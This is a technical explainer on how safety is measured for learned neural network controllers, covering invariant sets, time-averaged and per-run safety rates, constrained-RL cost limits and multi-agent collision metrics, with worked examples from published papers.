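# Safety Metrics for Learned Neural Network Controllers

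## Learned controllers, safe sets and invariant sets

A learned controller is a neural network that takes in the state of a physical or simulated system and returns the system's next input, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers use one when the control rule is hard to write by hand. They often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries different inputs, usually in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts it to favor those that earn more of a numerical reward. A safety metric measures how reliably the trained controller keeps the system out of states that its designer forbids. Because there are several such metrics, "99% safe" could mean that a robot spent 99% of its time clear of obstacles or that 99% of its test runs had no collision, and neither is a proof that no collision can happen.

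### The closed loop

The state x is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs still to come, fixes how the system will move. The dynamics f give the state's rate of change under an input u, ẋ = f(x, u), or, for a system that updates in steps, the next state, x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k). A controller is a function π that returns an input for each state, u = π(x). Substituting it into the dynamics makes the input disappear:

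ẋ = f(x, π(x))

The closed loop is the system together with the controller that drives it. Apart from noise, its future behaviour depends only on its current state. Even simple physics becomes hard to analyse when the controller is a neural network. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (2023) starts from a linear system, ẋ = Ax + Bu, and replaces the control input u with a network N(x). The resulting closed loop, ẋ = Ax + BN(x), is as nonlinear as the network.

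A trajectory is the path of the closed-loop system from a starting state. A run is one trajectory up to a fixed horizon T or an earlier termination, such as a crash. Reinforcement learning researchers also call a run an episode or a rollout.

One example is a car that a network steers along a straight lane at constant speed. Its state consists of y, the distance from the lane's centre in metres, and θ, the angle between the car's heading and the lane. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a discrete-time version of the standard "bicycle model" for such a car. In continuous time, the model is ẏ = v sin θ and θ̇ = (v/ℓ) tan u, where v is the speed, ℓ is the car's length and u is the steering angle. The car in the paper is 5 metres long and travels at 6 metres per second.

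Suppose the designer wants the car to stay within one metre of the lane's centre, which is the room a two-metre-wide car has in a four-metre lane. The safe set, the states the designer allows, is then every state with |y| ≤ 1, whatever the heading. All other states form the unsafe set.

### Safe now and safe for ever

A state can lie in the safe set even when no control input can prevent a later failure. *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* (Tan, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car travelling fast on a slippery surface towards an obstacle, where even full braking may not prevent the collision. As a rough illustration, a car at 50 km/h needs about 98 metres to stop with a friction coefficient of 0.1, which is plausible for ice, and about 14 metres on dry asphalt with a coefficient of 0.7. If the obstacle is 50 metres ahead and there is no way round it, the car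 on ice will hit it, even though the designer's safe set includes every state before the impact.

Such states are allowed but irrecoverable, because no input can prevent a later violation. The lane example has them too. If the steering angle cannot exceed 5 degrees, the tightest arc the car can drive has a radius R = ℓ/tan 5°, about 57 metres. Even at full opposite steering, a car that points outward by an angle θ moves another R(1 − cos θ) outward before it is parallel to the lane, which is 0.87 metres for 10 degrees. So a car half a metre left of centre and pointing 10 degrees left will cross the one-metre line about 0.6 seconds later, whatever the controller does. With a 20-degree steering limit, the same car would move only 0.21 metres further out and stay in the lane.

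The rest of the safe set consists of recoverable states, from which some inputs can keep the system safe forever. With the 5-degree limit, a car pointing outward by θ is recoverable if y + R(1 − cos θ) ≤ 1, where y is measured as positive towards the side the car is pointing to. Such a short formula is rare. The designer can usually write down the safe set in a line, but the border between recoverable and irrecoverable states depends on the dynamics and the input limits. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that computing this border exactly can be intractable, and is formally undecidable for sufficiently general hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

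Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) note in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that authors use the word "safe" inconsistently. By their definition, a robot that has stumbled beyond recovery but is not yet on the ground is in a safe state, though not a "viable" (recoverable) one. Tan and colleagues call only recoverable states safe, so by their definition the same robot is unsafe. A reported share of "safe states" can therefore differ a good deal depending on which definition is used.

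Violation counts also depend on how long a system can stay in irrecoverable states before a violation occurs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that a violation must follow within a fixed number of steps. Tan and colleagues make the same assumption, which they expect to hold for systems with reasonably strong actuators. If a run stopped half a second after the car reached the irrecoverable state described above, it would be recorded as having no violations.

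If the noise in a system has no upper bound, a large enough disturbance can always occur, so no controller can guarantee safety forever. Eisele and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition, in which a state is viable if some controller keeps the system safe with high probability up to a finite horizon.

### Forward and control invariance

A set C is forward-invariant if every closed-loop trajectory that starts in C stays there, so x(0) in C implies x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0. The controller is part of the closed loop, so a set that is invariant under one network may not be invariant under another. Forward invariance alone does not imply safety, because the set of all states, including unsafe ones, is forward-invariant for every controller. But if a forward-invariant set lies inside the safe set, a run that starts in it never leaves the safe set, however long the horizon. *On the Properties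 of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "safe set" in another sense, for a set that meets both requirements.

A set C is control-invariant if some admissible choice of inputs can keep the state inside it. In the stepwise version, every x in C must have some admissible input u with f(x, u) in C. Forward invariance differs only in requiring that u be π(x), the input the network returns. The recoverable states form the largest control-invariant set inside the safe set, which many authors call the viability kernel.

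That difference is enough to let a car leave its lane from a recoverable state. The recoverable states form a control-invariant set because the car can stay in the set by steering back as hard as possible until it is parallel to the lane, then holding the wheel straight. Suppose a badly trained network instead returns u = 0 in every state. A car that starts at the centre with a heading one degree off drifts outward at about 10 centimetres per second and crosses the line after nine and a half seconds, although it was recoverable until the last centimetre. The set is still control-invariant, since that property doesn't depend on the network.

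Even this network has a forward-invariant set inside the safe set, namely the states with |y| ≤ 1 and a heading of exactly zero. This set is a line in the plane of y and θ, so it has no area, and any bump in the road knocks the car off it. The whole set of recoverable states is forward-invariant only if the network acts correctly in every one of them. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states that a policy is safe if and only if, in each viable state, it takes an action that leads to another viable state.

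Li and colleagues show how one can compute a control-invariant set for the lane. They cut the allowed region into 1,024 small boxes and throw out the boxes for which their method finds no steering angle that moves the whole box into the boxes still left. Then they repeat this until nothing more drops out. With a 5-degree limit the procedure stopped at the 27th iteration, with a set smaller than the allowed region. With a 20-degree limit the set was the entire allowed region. (They keep both ends of the car within 0.75 metres of the centre, which already rules out large headings near the edge. The plain rule |y| ≤ 1 does not, and a car at exactly one metre with any outward heading is lost under every steering limit.)

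The procedure can wrongly discard a box because it works with bounds on where the car may go. For a similar car, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, sort states into those inside the largest control-invariant set, those outside it, and an undetermined remainder that shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Finding the inside states on their finest lane-keeping grid took under four seconds. Two state variables are an easy case, though, and Li and colleagues warn that the worst-case computation for their own method grows exponentially with the number of variables.

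In both papers, the neural network models the car rather than controlling it, so the sets describe what some choice of steering could achieve. The 20-degree result means that some steering can keep the car in the lane from every allowed state. It does not show whether a given learned controller would do so.

Training cannot always make a chosen set forward-invariant either. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025), which trains controllers for this purpose, notes that it is impossible for some sets. The one-metre band with all headings is one such set.

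### Why weights and rewards do not settle it

An engineer can often work out on paper what a hand-written rule will do, for instance "steer back five degrees for every metre of offset, and less as the car straightens". The engineer can't do this from a network's weights, because each output depends on all the layers and the closed loop feeds the result back in as input many times a second.

Feedback creates a separate problem. *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs* (2024) points out that errors compound through it, so a guarantee about the network in isolation (small changes in input cause only small changes in output) does not carry over to the closed loop. In the lane example, suppose the network's steering is off by a constant half a degree. If the rest of its output does nothing to correct the drift, the car goes from the centre to the one-metre line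 in under six seconds. If the rest of its output follows the hand-written rule above, the car can settle about 10 centimetres off centre and stay there with the same steering error.

Reward is available at the end of training, but it can fail to identify an unsafe controller. Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers for a simulated docking task, with mean rewards of 3.066, 2.994 and 3.003. In sampled runs from the region they wanted to certify, the first two had no violations, but the third stayed safe in only 75.9% of runs. Repairing it later raised its reward to 3.060, so the failures had lowered its reward, but by far too little to distinguish it from the other two beforehand.

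In experiments by Tan and colleagues, neither return nor training error reliably indicated how often a network's estimates met the conditions for a barrier function, a kind of safety certificate. They trained networks on CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, to estimate how long the system can stay safe from a given state. They then measured the share of sampled states where the estimates met the conditions. A plain network and one with bounded output earned nearly the same return, 493 and 500, but met the conditions at 48% and 75% of states. Adding direct supervision on unsafe states to the plain network lowered its training error to 0.96, compared with 2.09 for the bounded network, but it still met the conditions at only 60% of states.

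### What a metric averages over

Most safety metrics for these controllers are averages that give the share of yes answers when a yes-or-no test is applied many times. The others are claims about every state. To interpret an average, a reader needs to know what it is taken over.

- An average over time is the share of a drive that the car spent within one metre of the centre.
- An average over runs is the share of drives in which the car never left that band.
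- An average over agents, where several cars share the road, is the share of cars that never left it.
- An average over states needs no drive at all: it is the share of sampled positions and headings that pass some test, for instance that the car is not approaching the edge too fast.
- An average over boundary area is the share of a set's edge on which somebody has proved that the state cannot cross outward.
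- A claim about every state, such as forward invariance, has no share to report, and one exception makes it false.

An average also depends on how the tester samples the cases. In the same test, the same docking controller was safe in 75.9% of runs from the region to be certified and 96.0% of runs from a wider circle of starting points.

A controller can pass every simulated run without being proved safe. Kresse and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car and found no violations in 1,000 runs, but their verifier could not certify it because the computed set of states the car might reach touched an obstacle after three steps. They leave open whether the sampling missed a rare failure or the verifier's bounds were too cautious.

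## The share of time spent in safe states

The average over time takes the least work to compute: add up how long the system stayed outside the unsafe set and divide by the length of the run. Qin, Sun and Fan (2022), in *SABLAS*, call the result the absolute safety rate. For a run of length T it is

R = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[x(t) is not unsafe] dt

where 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. A car that spends 3 seconds of a 60-second drive more than a metre from the lane's centre has R = 57/60, or 95%.

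A log records the state only at intervals, so testers estimate R as the fraction of recorded states that lie outside the unsafe set. This estimate can miss short violations that fall between two entries. For example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second moves one metre between entries in a log with ten entries a second, so the log may not show that a rotor touched a lamp post.

R also depends on the horizon T. In the lane example, the car whose network never steers permanently leaves the safe set after 9.5 seconds, so its R is 100% over nine seconds, 95% over ten, and under 10% over a hundred. For a car that weaves across the line in a regular pattern, R settles to a fixed value as T grows, so the horizon matters much less.

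Where many agents share a space, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, average over the N agents as well as over time:

R = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[agent i is safe at time t] dt

An agent counts as unsafe while its distance to another agent is smaller than the diagonal of its own bounding box. The controllers were trained with 8 simulated drones and tested with up to 1,024. A per-agent average makes results comparable across group sizes, but the same percentage represents more total unsafe time in a larger group. With 8 drones, a score of 99.9% means that one pair was too close for 0.4% of the run. With 1,024 drones, it means that one pair was too close for about half the run, or several pairs at once for less. The paper's definition of a safe multi-agent system is stricter than this metric because it requires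 every agent to be safe at every moment. The paper states that its method does not guarantee this.

### Cost in safe reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers mostly report the same quantity as a cost. In their usual setting, the constrained Markov decision process, the environment returns a reward and a cost at every step, and the controller should earn as much reward as it can while its expected total cost stays at or below a limit d. Suppose every step in the unsafe set costs 1 and every other step costs 0. The total cost C of a run is then its number of unsafe steps, and with T counted in steps,

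C / T = 1 − R

A common limit on cost per episode is 25. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use it in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, where they call a controller safe if its cost stays below that number. To compare CRAX with Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind, they fix the episode at 1,000 steps, the same length as the example loop in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, a cost of 25 in 1,000 steps corresponds to R = 97.5%. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds for their four-legged "Ant" robot, so in the task with a speed limit, a cost of 25 equals 1.25 seconds of speeding in a 50-second episode.

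The conversion fails when the cost is graded. Some tasks in *CRAX* assign a higher cost the deeper the robot is inside a hazard, add up the costs from several hazards, or impose a one-off cost for a fall. A total cost of 25 can then come from 25 steps at the full cost or 250 steps at a tenth of it, and 1 − R is ten times larger in the second case. The definition of an unsafe state also varies between tasks. In the tasks that *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes, a robot incurs cost for entering a hazard region, leaving a permitted one or moving too fast, and a simulated car has to avoid hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. Going slightly too fast can incur the same cost as a crash.

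Discounting changes the number much more. Many training methods multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses γ = 0.99 for all eleven methods it compares. At that value, a violation at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start, and a violation at step 500 counts less than 1% as much. If two controllers each spend 25 of 1,000 steps in the unsafe set, both have R = 97.5%, but the discounted cost is 22.2 if those steps come first and about 0.001 if they come last.

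A discounted cost limit of 25, taken literally, allows an even lower share of time in safe states. A controller that stays safe for the first 138 steps and is unsafe for the remaining 862 has a discounted cost just under 25, so it meets the limit with R = 13.8%.

A limit of zero removes this problem. Costs are never negative and every weight γᵗ is positive, so the discounted sum is zero only if no step incurs a cost. With any other limit, the reader needs to know which quantity it applies to. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety-Gymnasium's predecessor, Safety Gym, allows for a discounted total, an undiscounted total over a fixed horizon, or a long-run average per step. The long-run average equals 1 − R when each unsafe step has a cost of 1.

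Current benchmarks usually report undiscounted totals or something close to them. Tomilin and colleagues state their constraint in discounted form but report the undiscounted cost of the final controller, averaged over 128 test episodes. Papers on offline learning, where the controller learns only from recorded runs, tend to report a normalised cost, which is the cost divided by the limit. *EpiFlow* (2026), for example, reports this over 500 test episodes and five training repetitions, and marks values of 1 or more as unsafe.

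Converting a normalised cost to a share of time requires both the cost limit and the episode length, which varies a lot between tasks. *GAS* (2026) lists 100 steps for a task where a ball-shaped robot runs forward and 500 for one where a four-legged robot circles. If each unsafe step adds one unit of cost, a cost of 20 means the ball-shaped robot was unsafe for 20% of its episode, while the four-legged robot was unsafe for 4%.

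Wagner and colleagues object to any limit above zero when a violation is a catastrophe. They argue that a positive limit suits things like battery use or wear, where some harm is acceptable if it stays rare, but that no amount of hitting people is acceptable. On a task in which a small robot drives to a goal among hazards, their own method had an average cost of 18, well within the usual safety limit of 25, although about a third of its episodes included a violation. When they raised the limit for the other methods from 0 to 15, those methods used the extra allowance, and on the easier tasks they became much less safe without earning substantially more reward. A reported R may therefore reflect the limit chosen for training as much as the controller's ability.

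Ray and colleagues' "cost rate" is the average cost over the whole of training, including the mistakes made by early versions of the controller. It is the right measure if the robot learns in the real world, where each of those mistakes does damage. It is easily mistaken for 1 − R, but it doesn't describe the final controller.

### The relative safety rate

A drone in an empty sky can have R = 100% with no ability to avoid anything. To correct for how dangerous the setting is, Qin, Sun and Fan compare the controller with a baseline. Let R₂ be the rate of the baseline and R₁ that of the new controller. The baseline is unsafe for a share 1 − R₂ of the time and the new controller for 1 − R₁, so the reduction is (1 − R₂) − (1 − R₁) = R₁ − R₂. Dividing by what there was to remove gives

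relative safety rate = (R₁ − R₂) / (1 − R₂)

which is the share of the baseline's unsafe time that the new controller removes.

| Baseline R₂ | New controller R₁ | Unsafe seconds in 1,000, baseline → new | Relative safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 100 → 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 10 → 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 10 → 50 | −4 |
| 1 | any | 0 → any | undefined |

The value can be at most 1 but has no lower limit. A value of 1 means that the new controller spends no time in unsafe states, 0 means that the amount of unsafe time is unchanged, and −4 means that the new controller has five times as much unsafe time as the baseline. When the baseline is already very safe, tiny differences change the value a lot. For example, going from 99.9% to 99.8% safe time gives −1, although it adds only one unsafe second in a thousand. The case in the last row is also a problem in practice, because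 the baseline will meet no traffic in some test runs. Averaging R₁ and R₂ over all runs before dividing avoids this, as long as the baseline was unsafe at least once.

Controllers with the same relative rate can have different absolute rates. For example, a relative rate of 0.9 could come from a controller that is safe 99% of the time (with R₂ = 0.90) or 95% of the time (with R₂ = 0.50). Papers should therefore report R₂ with the relative rate, so that readers can work out what share of the time the system was unsafe.

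### The SABLAS experiment

SABLAS presents a method for training a controller together with a barrier function without an exact model of the system. It tests the method in simulation on a drone delivering packages in a city among 1,024 other drones, and on a ship crossing a valley among 32 other ships. There are fewer ships because they are large, slow to turn and confined to two dimensions. The baseline for the relative safety rate is a "nominal" controller that follows a planned route to the goal and ignores traffic.

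The experiments compared SABLAS with three safe reinforcement learning methods. CPO tries to keep every training update within the cost limit, while PPO-Safe and TRPO-Safe each add an adjustable penalty on cost to a standard learning algorithm. For these three, each step in the dangerous set had a cost of 1 and the limit was 0, so they were training towards R = 1. They ran for ten million steps, while SABLAS used one million samples, plus ten thousand to a hundred thousand to fit a rough model of the vehicle. All the methods trained with the other vehicles standing still. Each was then tested both with still traffic and with traffic moving along its own routes, in 50 random runs per method.

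SABLAS had a relative safety rate and a task completion rate both near 1.0, where completion means reaching the goal before time runs out. The paper plots these results but doesn't tabulate them. None of the other methods achieved both, and the safer ones completed fewer tasks. According to the paper, TRPO-Safe tended to brake when a collision was close, which made it less likely to arrive before the episode ended. The SABLAS controller steered between the other vehicles without slowing down much.

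The success with moving traffic is the more interesting result because the controller had trained only with stationary vehicles, but it comes from just 50 simulated runs. The authors say that their method cannot guarantee the barrier conditions over the whole state space, because the training samples are finite, and that violations may occur in testing even after the training error reaches zero. They know of no error bound for test conditions that differ from training conditions, as in their moving-traffic test. Verification tools could search for counterexamples, but the authors consider them too slow for large networks. They add that errors in the fitted model can also reduce safety.

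Later papers such as *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving* (2024) still compare against SABLAS, but "safety rate" no longer reliably means a share of time. *BarrierFormer* (2026), which also concerns learned barrier functions, defines it as the share of episodes without a collision. A controller that touches an obstacle for one step in every thousand-step episode scores 99.9% by the SABLAS definition and 0% by the *BarrierFormer* definition.

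### When a run ends early

The integral in R runs to time T, but many runs end earlier, so the result depends on how the missing time is counted. Suppose a drone crashes 20 seconds into a 100-second run, and the simulator records the crash as one unsafe step of 0.1 seconds and stops. The share of time spent in safe states is 99.5% over the 20 seconds that elapsed. Over the full 100 seconds, it is 99.9% if the missing 80 seconds count as safe and about 20% if they count as unsafe.

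The 99.9% score is hard to defend. Under that rule, a controller that crashes in every run scores 99.9% no matter when it crashes, which is higher than the score of a controller that never crashes but spends a second of each run slightly too close to a wall. Dividing by elapsed time penalises early crashes more, but only mildly, since a run that crashes after one second still scores about 91%.

When a violation is permanent, such as a drone crash, it makes sense to count the rest of the run as unsafe. R is then the survival time divided by the horizon T, so it depends heavily on T. The crash at 20 seconds would score 2% in a 1,000-second run. When the system can undo the violation, such as drifting over a lane marking or exceeding a speed limit, it is better to let the run continue and measure what happens.

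Some simulators also let runs continue through collisions. Qin, Zhang and colleagues note that an agent may enter the dangerous set many times before it reaches its goal. This keeps every run the same length, but R then measures how long the vehicles overlap, which is an odd way to grade collisions. If two drones pass through each other over a distance of one metre, they are unsafe for one second at a relative speed of 1 metre per second, but for only a tenth of a second at 10 metres per second. The faster collision would do far more harm but lowers R by a tenth as much.

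Termination rules affect cumulative cost in the same way. In *CRAX*, an episode ends when a walking robot falls, meaning its torso leaves a set range of heights or angles. Episodes with the simulated cheetah or the robot arm never end early. One of the walking tasks adds cost for the fall itself, but the speed-limit task counts only speeding. If each speeding step adds 1, a humanoid that runs too fast from the start and falls after 20 steps would have a cost of 20 and count as safe under a limit of 25. The fall would show up in its low reward but not in its cost.

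R can also be misleading for runs that end in success. Say a slow drone takes 200 seconds per delivery and is unsafe for 2 of them, and a fast one takes 50 seconds and is unsafe for 1. The slow drone has the better R, 99% against 98%, but it spends twice as long in danger per delivery. If the job is a fixed number of deliveries, unsafe seconds per delivery is the more useful figure.

### Controllers that stay safe by doing nothing

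A robot that starts in a safe state and never moves has R = 100%, as long as nothing runs into it. Training can push controllers towards this, because avoiding the task is often the easiest way to avoid its hazards. In recordings of their trained controllers, Wagner and colleagues saw that those trained with CPO and a related method, C-TRPO, sometimes swam backwards or stayed in place on a task that rewards swimming forward under a speed limit. CPO did better on cost there, averaging 0.016 against 0.87 for their own method, but its reward was −3.8 against 49.

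The results of Tomilin and colleagues show the same pattern across a benchmark of eight tasks, each run at three levels of difficulty. PPOLag, which like PPO-Safe adjusts a penalty on cost during training, stayed under the cost limit in 96% of the 24 combinations, more than any other method, but had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O stayed under the limit in 71% and had the highest reward among the safe methods in eight.

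This is why a task completion rate or a reward has to appear next to R. Combining the two into one score brings the ambiguity back. Qin, Zhang and colleagues also report an average reward that gives an agent 10 points for reaching its goal and subtracts 1 each time it enters the dangerous set. An agent that never moves scores 0, and so does one that enters the dangerous set ten times on the way to its goal. Ray and colleagues argue for keeping safety and task performance separate because a designer who combines them cannot check beforehand which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want.

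Even separate averages for safety and completion can mislead, because the safe runs may not be the ones that reach the goal. A controller might reach the goal in half its runs, always with a brief collision, and sit still in the other half. Its completion rate would be 50% and its R would be high, but it would never have completed the task safely. *BarrierFormer* therefore also reports a success rate, which counts only episodes in which the robot avoided every collision and reached its goal.

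### Where the time average is useful

Despite these problems, R is easy to compute. A tester needs only a log of states and a test for whether a state is unsafe, which the designer already has. The tester can therefore compute R without a model of the dynamics, access to the network's weights or a barrier function, even for a system that nobody can analyse. R also suits requirements about time, such as keeping a motor below a certain temperature for all but a small part of its working life.

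R is most informative for comparing controllers that all have some violations, as most do on hard tasks. Tomilin and colleagues show the paths of two controllers in a task that rewards circling fast inside a boundary. PPO, which ignores cost, circles outside the boundary for the entire episode. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its estimated cost is over the limit, stays inside and briefly grazes one hazard. Neither run would add to a count of violation-free runs, but R is close to 0 for PPO and close to 1 for CRPO.

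## Violations per run and per agent, and how deep they go

A tester who asks only whether a run contained a violation treats a brief graze and a whole episode out of bounds alike. For M test runs of length T, the run safety rate is the share of runs that stayed safe throughout:

S_run = (1/M) Σⱼ 1[run j is safe at every t from 0 to T]

One unsafe moment takes a run out of the count, whatever the controller does before or after it. Where N agents share each run, the agent safety rate applies the same test to each agent:

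S_agent = (1/MN) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[agent i is safe at every t in run j]

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) uses the agent rate for large groups of simulated cars and drones. In its example, 15 of 100 agents collide at some step, so the agent rate is 85%, while the run safety rate for the same run is zero. An agent that touches another for a single step counts the same as one that spends the whole run inside an obstacle, and once an agent has collided, further collisions don't count against it. The 15 agents could have been in as few as eight collisions or in hundreds, since a single collision between two agents makes both count as unsafe.

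### One name for several rates

Zhang, So and their co-authors call this figure the "safety rate". Qin, Sun and Fan use the same name for a share of time, and *BarrierFormer* uses it for a share of episodes, so the papers' figures are not directly comparable. Even papers co-written by Chuchu Fan use different definitions. The 2021 and 2022 papers average over time, while *GCBF+* and its predecessor count agents. That predecessor, *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (Zhang, Garg and Fan, 2023), calls another group's safety rate "slightly misleading" because it measures the share of collision-free states.

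The choice of rate can change the result greatly. If each of the 15 colliding agents is in contact for 4 steps of a 4,096-step run, the time average over all 100 agents is 99.985%, the agent safety rate is 85% and the run safety rate is 0%. The time average is always at least as high as the agent rate, because an agent that is never unsafe contributes no unsafe time. The agent rate is always at least as high as the run rate, because a run with no violation contains no unsafe agent.

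### Two controllers with the same time average

Suppose an engineer tests two controllers in 100 runs of 100 seconds each. In two runs, controller A leaves the safe set at 50 seconds and stays out. Controller B leaves it for one second in every run.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 2 | 100 |
| Unsafe time in each of those runs | 50 s | 1 s |
| Total unsafe time in 10,000 s | 100 s | 100 s |
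| Time-averaged safety rate | 99% | 99% |
| Run safety rate | 98% | 0% |

Which controller is preferable depends on the consequences of a violation, which neither rate measures. If leaving the safe set means hitting a wall, B crashes every time and A is far better. If it means drifting over a lane marking on an empty road, B's violations are a nuisance, while A twice drove outside its lane for 50 seconds and showed no sign of returning.

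### How far apart the rates can be

The time average does put limits on the run safety rate. Let X be the number of unsafe steps in a run of T steps, and let V be 1 if the run has any violation and 0 if it has none. A run without a violation has X = 0, and a run with one has between 1 and T unsafe steps, so in every run

V ≤ X ≤ T·V

Now take the mean over runs. The mean of V is the probability P of any violation, and the mean of X is Tp, where p = 1 − R is the mean unsafe fraction. This gives P ≤ Tp and Tp ≤ TP. Since a probability can't exceed 1,

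p ≤ P ≤ min(1, Tp)

The proof needs no assumption about the dynamics or about whether violations at different steps are independent. P equals the lower limit p when every run with a violation is unsafe at every step, and equals Tp when every such run has exactly one unsafe step.

For long runs, the upper limit is very weak. The test runs in *GCBF+* last 4,096 steps. A controller that is safe 99.9% of the time has Tp = 4.1, so its run safety rate could be anything from 0% to 99.9%. For the bound to guarantee a violation probability below 1%, p must be below 0.01/4096, or about 2.4 in a million. Over 96 runs of that length, this allows about one unsafe step.

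If each violation lasts at least m steps, the bound tightens to P ≤ Tp/m, so with m = 10 the requirement relaxes to about 24 in a million. In continuous time, a violation can be arbitrarily short, so P has no upper bound below 1.

If d is the mean unsafe fraction among runs that had a violation, then P = p/d exactly. For controller A, d is 0.5, so P = 0.01/0.5 = 2%. For controller B, d is 0.01, so P = 0.01/0.01 = 100%. Readers can therefore calculate d when a paper reports both R and the run safety rate.

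The same argument relates the agent safety rate to the run safety rate. If q = 1 − S_agent is the mean share of agents with a violation, then q ≤ P ≤ min(1, Nq). With three agents and an agent safety rate of 99.8%, the run safety rate is between 99.4% and 99.8%. With 1,000 agents, the range is 0% to 99.8%, depending on whether violations cluster in a few runs or spread over all of them.

### GCBF+ and its successors

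Zhang, So and colleagues trained a controller together with a barrier function, using a graph neural network. The network takes in whichever neighbours an agent can sense, so it works for groups of any size. They trained with 8 agents and 8 obstacles and tested with up to 1,024 agents. For each setting, they drew 32 random sets of starting points and goals and ran three separately trained controllers on each, for 96 runs. The simulator has no collision physics, so an agent that collides keeps moving and can still reach its goal. They therefore also report a success rate, the share of agents that reach their goal without ever colliding.

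With 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents succeeded in two environments with linear dynamics. This is impressive for a controller trained with eight agents, but a 98% success rate still means about 20 failed agents per run. Success was lower in the environments with nonlinear dynamics, where the paper reports a rate of over 55% for GCBF+ and under 10% for the 2023 method.

A hand-written barrier function with a cautious setting was about as safe as GCBF+, but far fewer of its agents reached their goals. With InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method, nearly all agents arrived however crowded the space became, but many more of them collided on the way.

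Safety rates per run and per agent can only fall as a run gets longer, so they depend on how much danger each agent meets during the run. A controller with a constant risk per second that is safe in 98% of 100-second runs would be safe in about 82% of 1,000-second runs. Zhang, Garg and Fan found a similar effect with distance. When they enlarged the space to keep the density of agents constant, the success rate still fell as the number of agents grew, because agents had further to travel and met more neighbours. When they also capped each agent's trip at 4 units, the success rate stayed at 97.1% or higher for all three vehicles with up to 4,096 agents. Their runs lasted 2,000 or 2,500 steps, so their rates have the same definition as those in *GCBF+* but cover a different amount of exposure.

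Several successors report agent rates close to 100%, mostly for much smaller groups. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) extends the approach to systems with unknown dynamics. Its main comparison uses three agents, again with three training seeds and 32 starting conditions, and another test uses up to seven agents. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) sets zero violations as its training target and reports a safety rate similar to that of the most conservative method in its comparison.

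*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports agent safety rates from 98.58% to 99.87% across six environments. A learned planner picks short-term goals, and a fixed controller corrects each movement to keep the agent within its constraints. Guo, Zhao and colleagues prove that this keeps all agents safe under stated assumptions. They attribute the remaining violations to three causes. The simulation moves in steps, while the proof is for continuous time. Each agent also takes only its nearest neighbours into account and can't see everything around it.

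Without the learned planner, the fixed controller kept 97.60% of agents safe in one environment, but only 49.17% both stayed safe and reached their goals. Adding the planner raised the share that did both to 87.29%.

Crowding remains a problem for GCBF+ itself. In *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use it as the collision-avoidance layer beneath a planner that assigns each agent a sequence of places to visit. They measured a safety rate of 95% with 32 agents and 42% with 128, and note that the *GCBF+* tests with 128 agents used a map roughly three times as large. They define their success rate per run but don't say whether these safety rates are shares of agents or of runs. If 42% is a share of agents, about 74 of the 128 collided in an average run. If it is a share of runs, 58% of runs had at least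 one collision, possibly involving only two agents.

### Depth and duration

To separate a graze from a long excursion, the tester needs a function h of the state that is negative in unsafe states and non-negative elsewhere. In the lane example, h = 1 − |y| works, and its value is the distance in metres to the line. Three quantities then describe the violations in a run:

- The minimum margin is m = min h(x(t)) over all t from 0 to T. If m is negative, the depth of the violation is −m.
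- The violation time fraction is (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[h(x(t)) < 0] dt. It equals 1 − R if h is negative in exactly the unsafe states.
- The longest violation is the length of the longest unbroken interval on which h(x(t)) < 0.

The minimum margin is also useful for comparing runs without violations. If two cars both finish without a violation, one with m = 0.4 metres had more room for error than one with m = 0.01 metres.

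*Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) reports the minimum of h, the fraction of time with h < 0 and the average distance to the obstacle. Its controller keeps a drone away from obstacles while a neural network learns in flight how wind or other disturbances change the drone's motion. The paper compares this controller with earlier adaptive controllers that assume a simpler form for the disturbance.

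In one simulation, the robot's planned path is a circle of radius 2 metres around the centre of a spherical obstacle of radius 3 metres, so the controller must override the plan all the way round. In the version shown below, an unmodelled force also pulls the robot inwards. In the physical test, a 38-gram drone flies a figure of eight in a wind of 7.6 metres per second and must stay at least a metre from the centres of two obstacles. The simulation results are means over 10 trials, and the drone results are means over 5.

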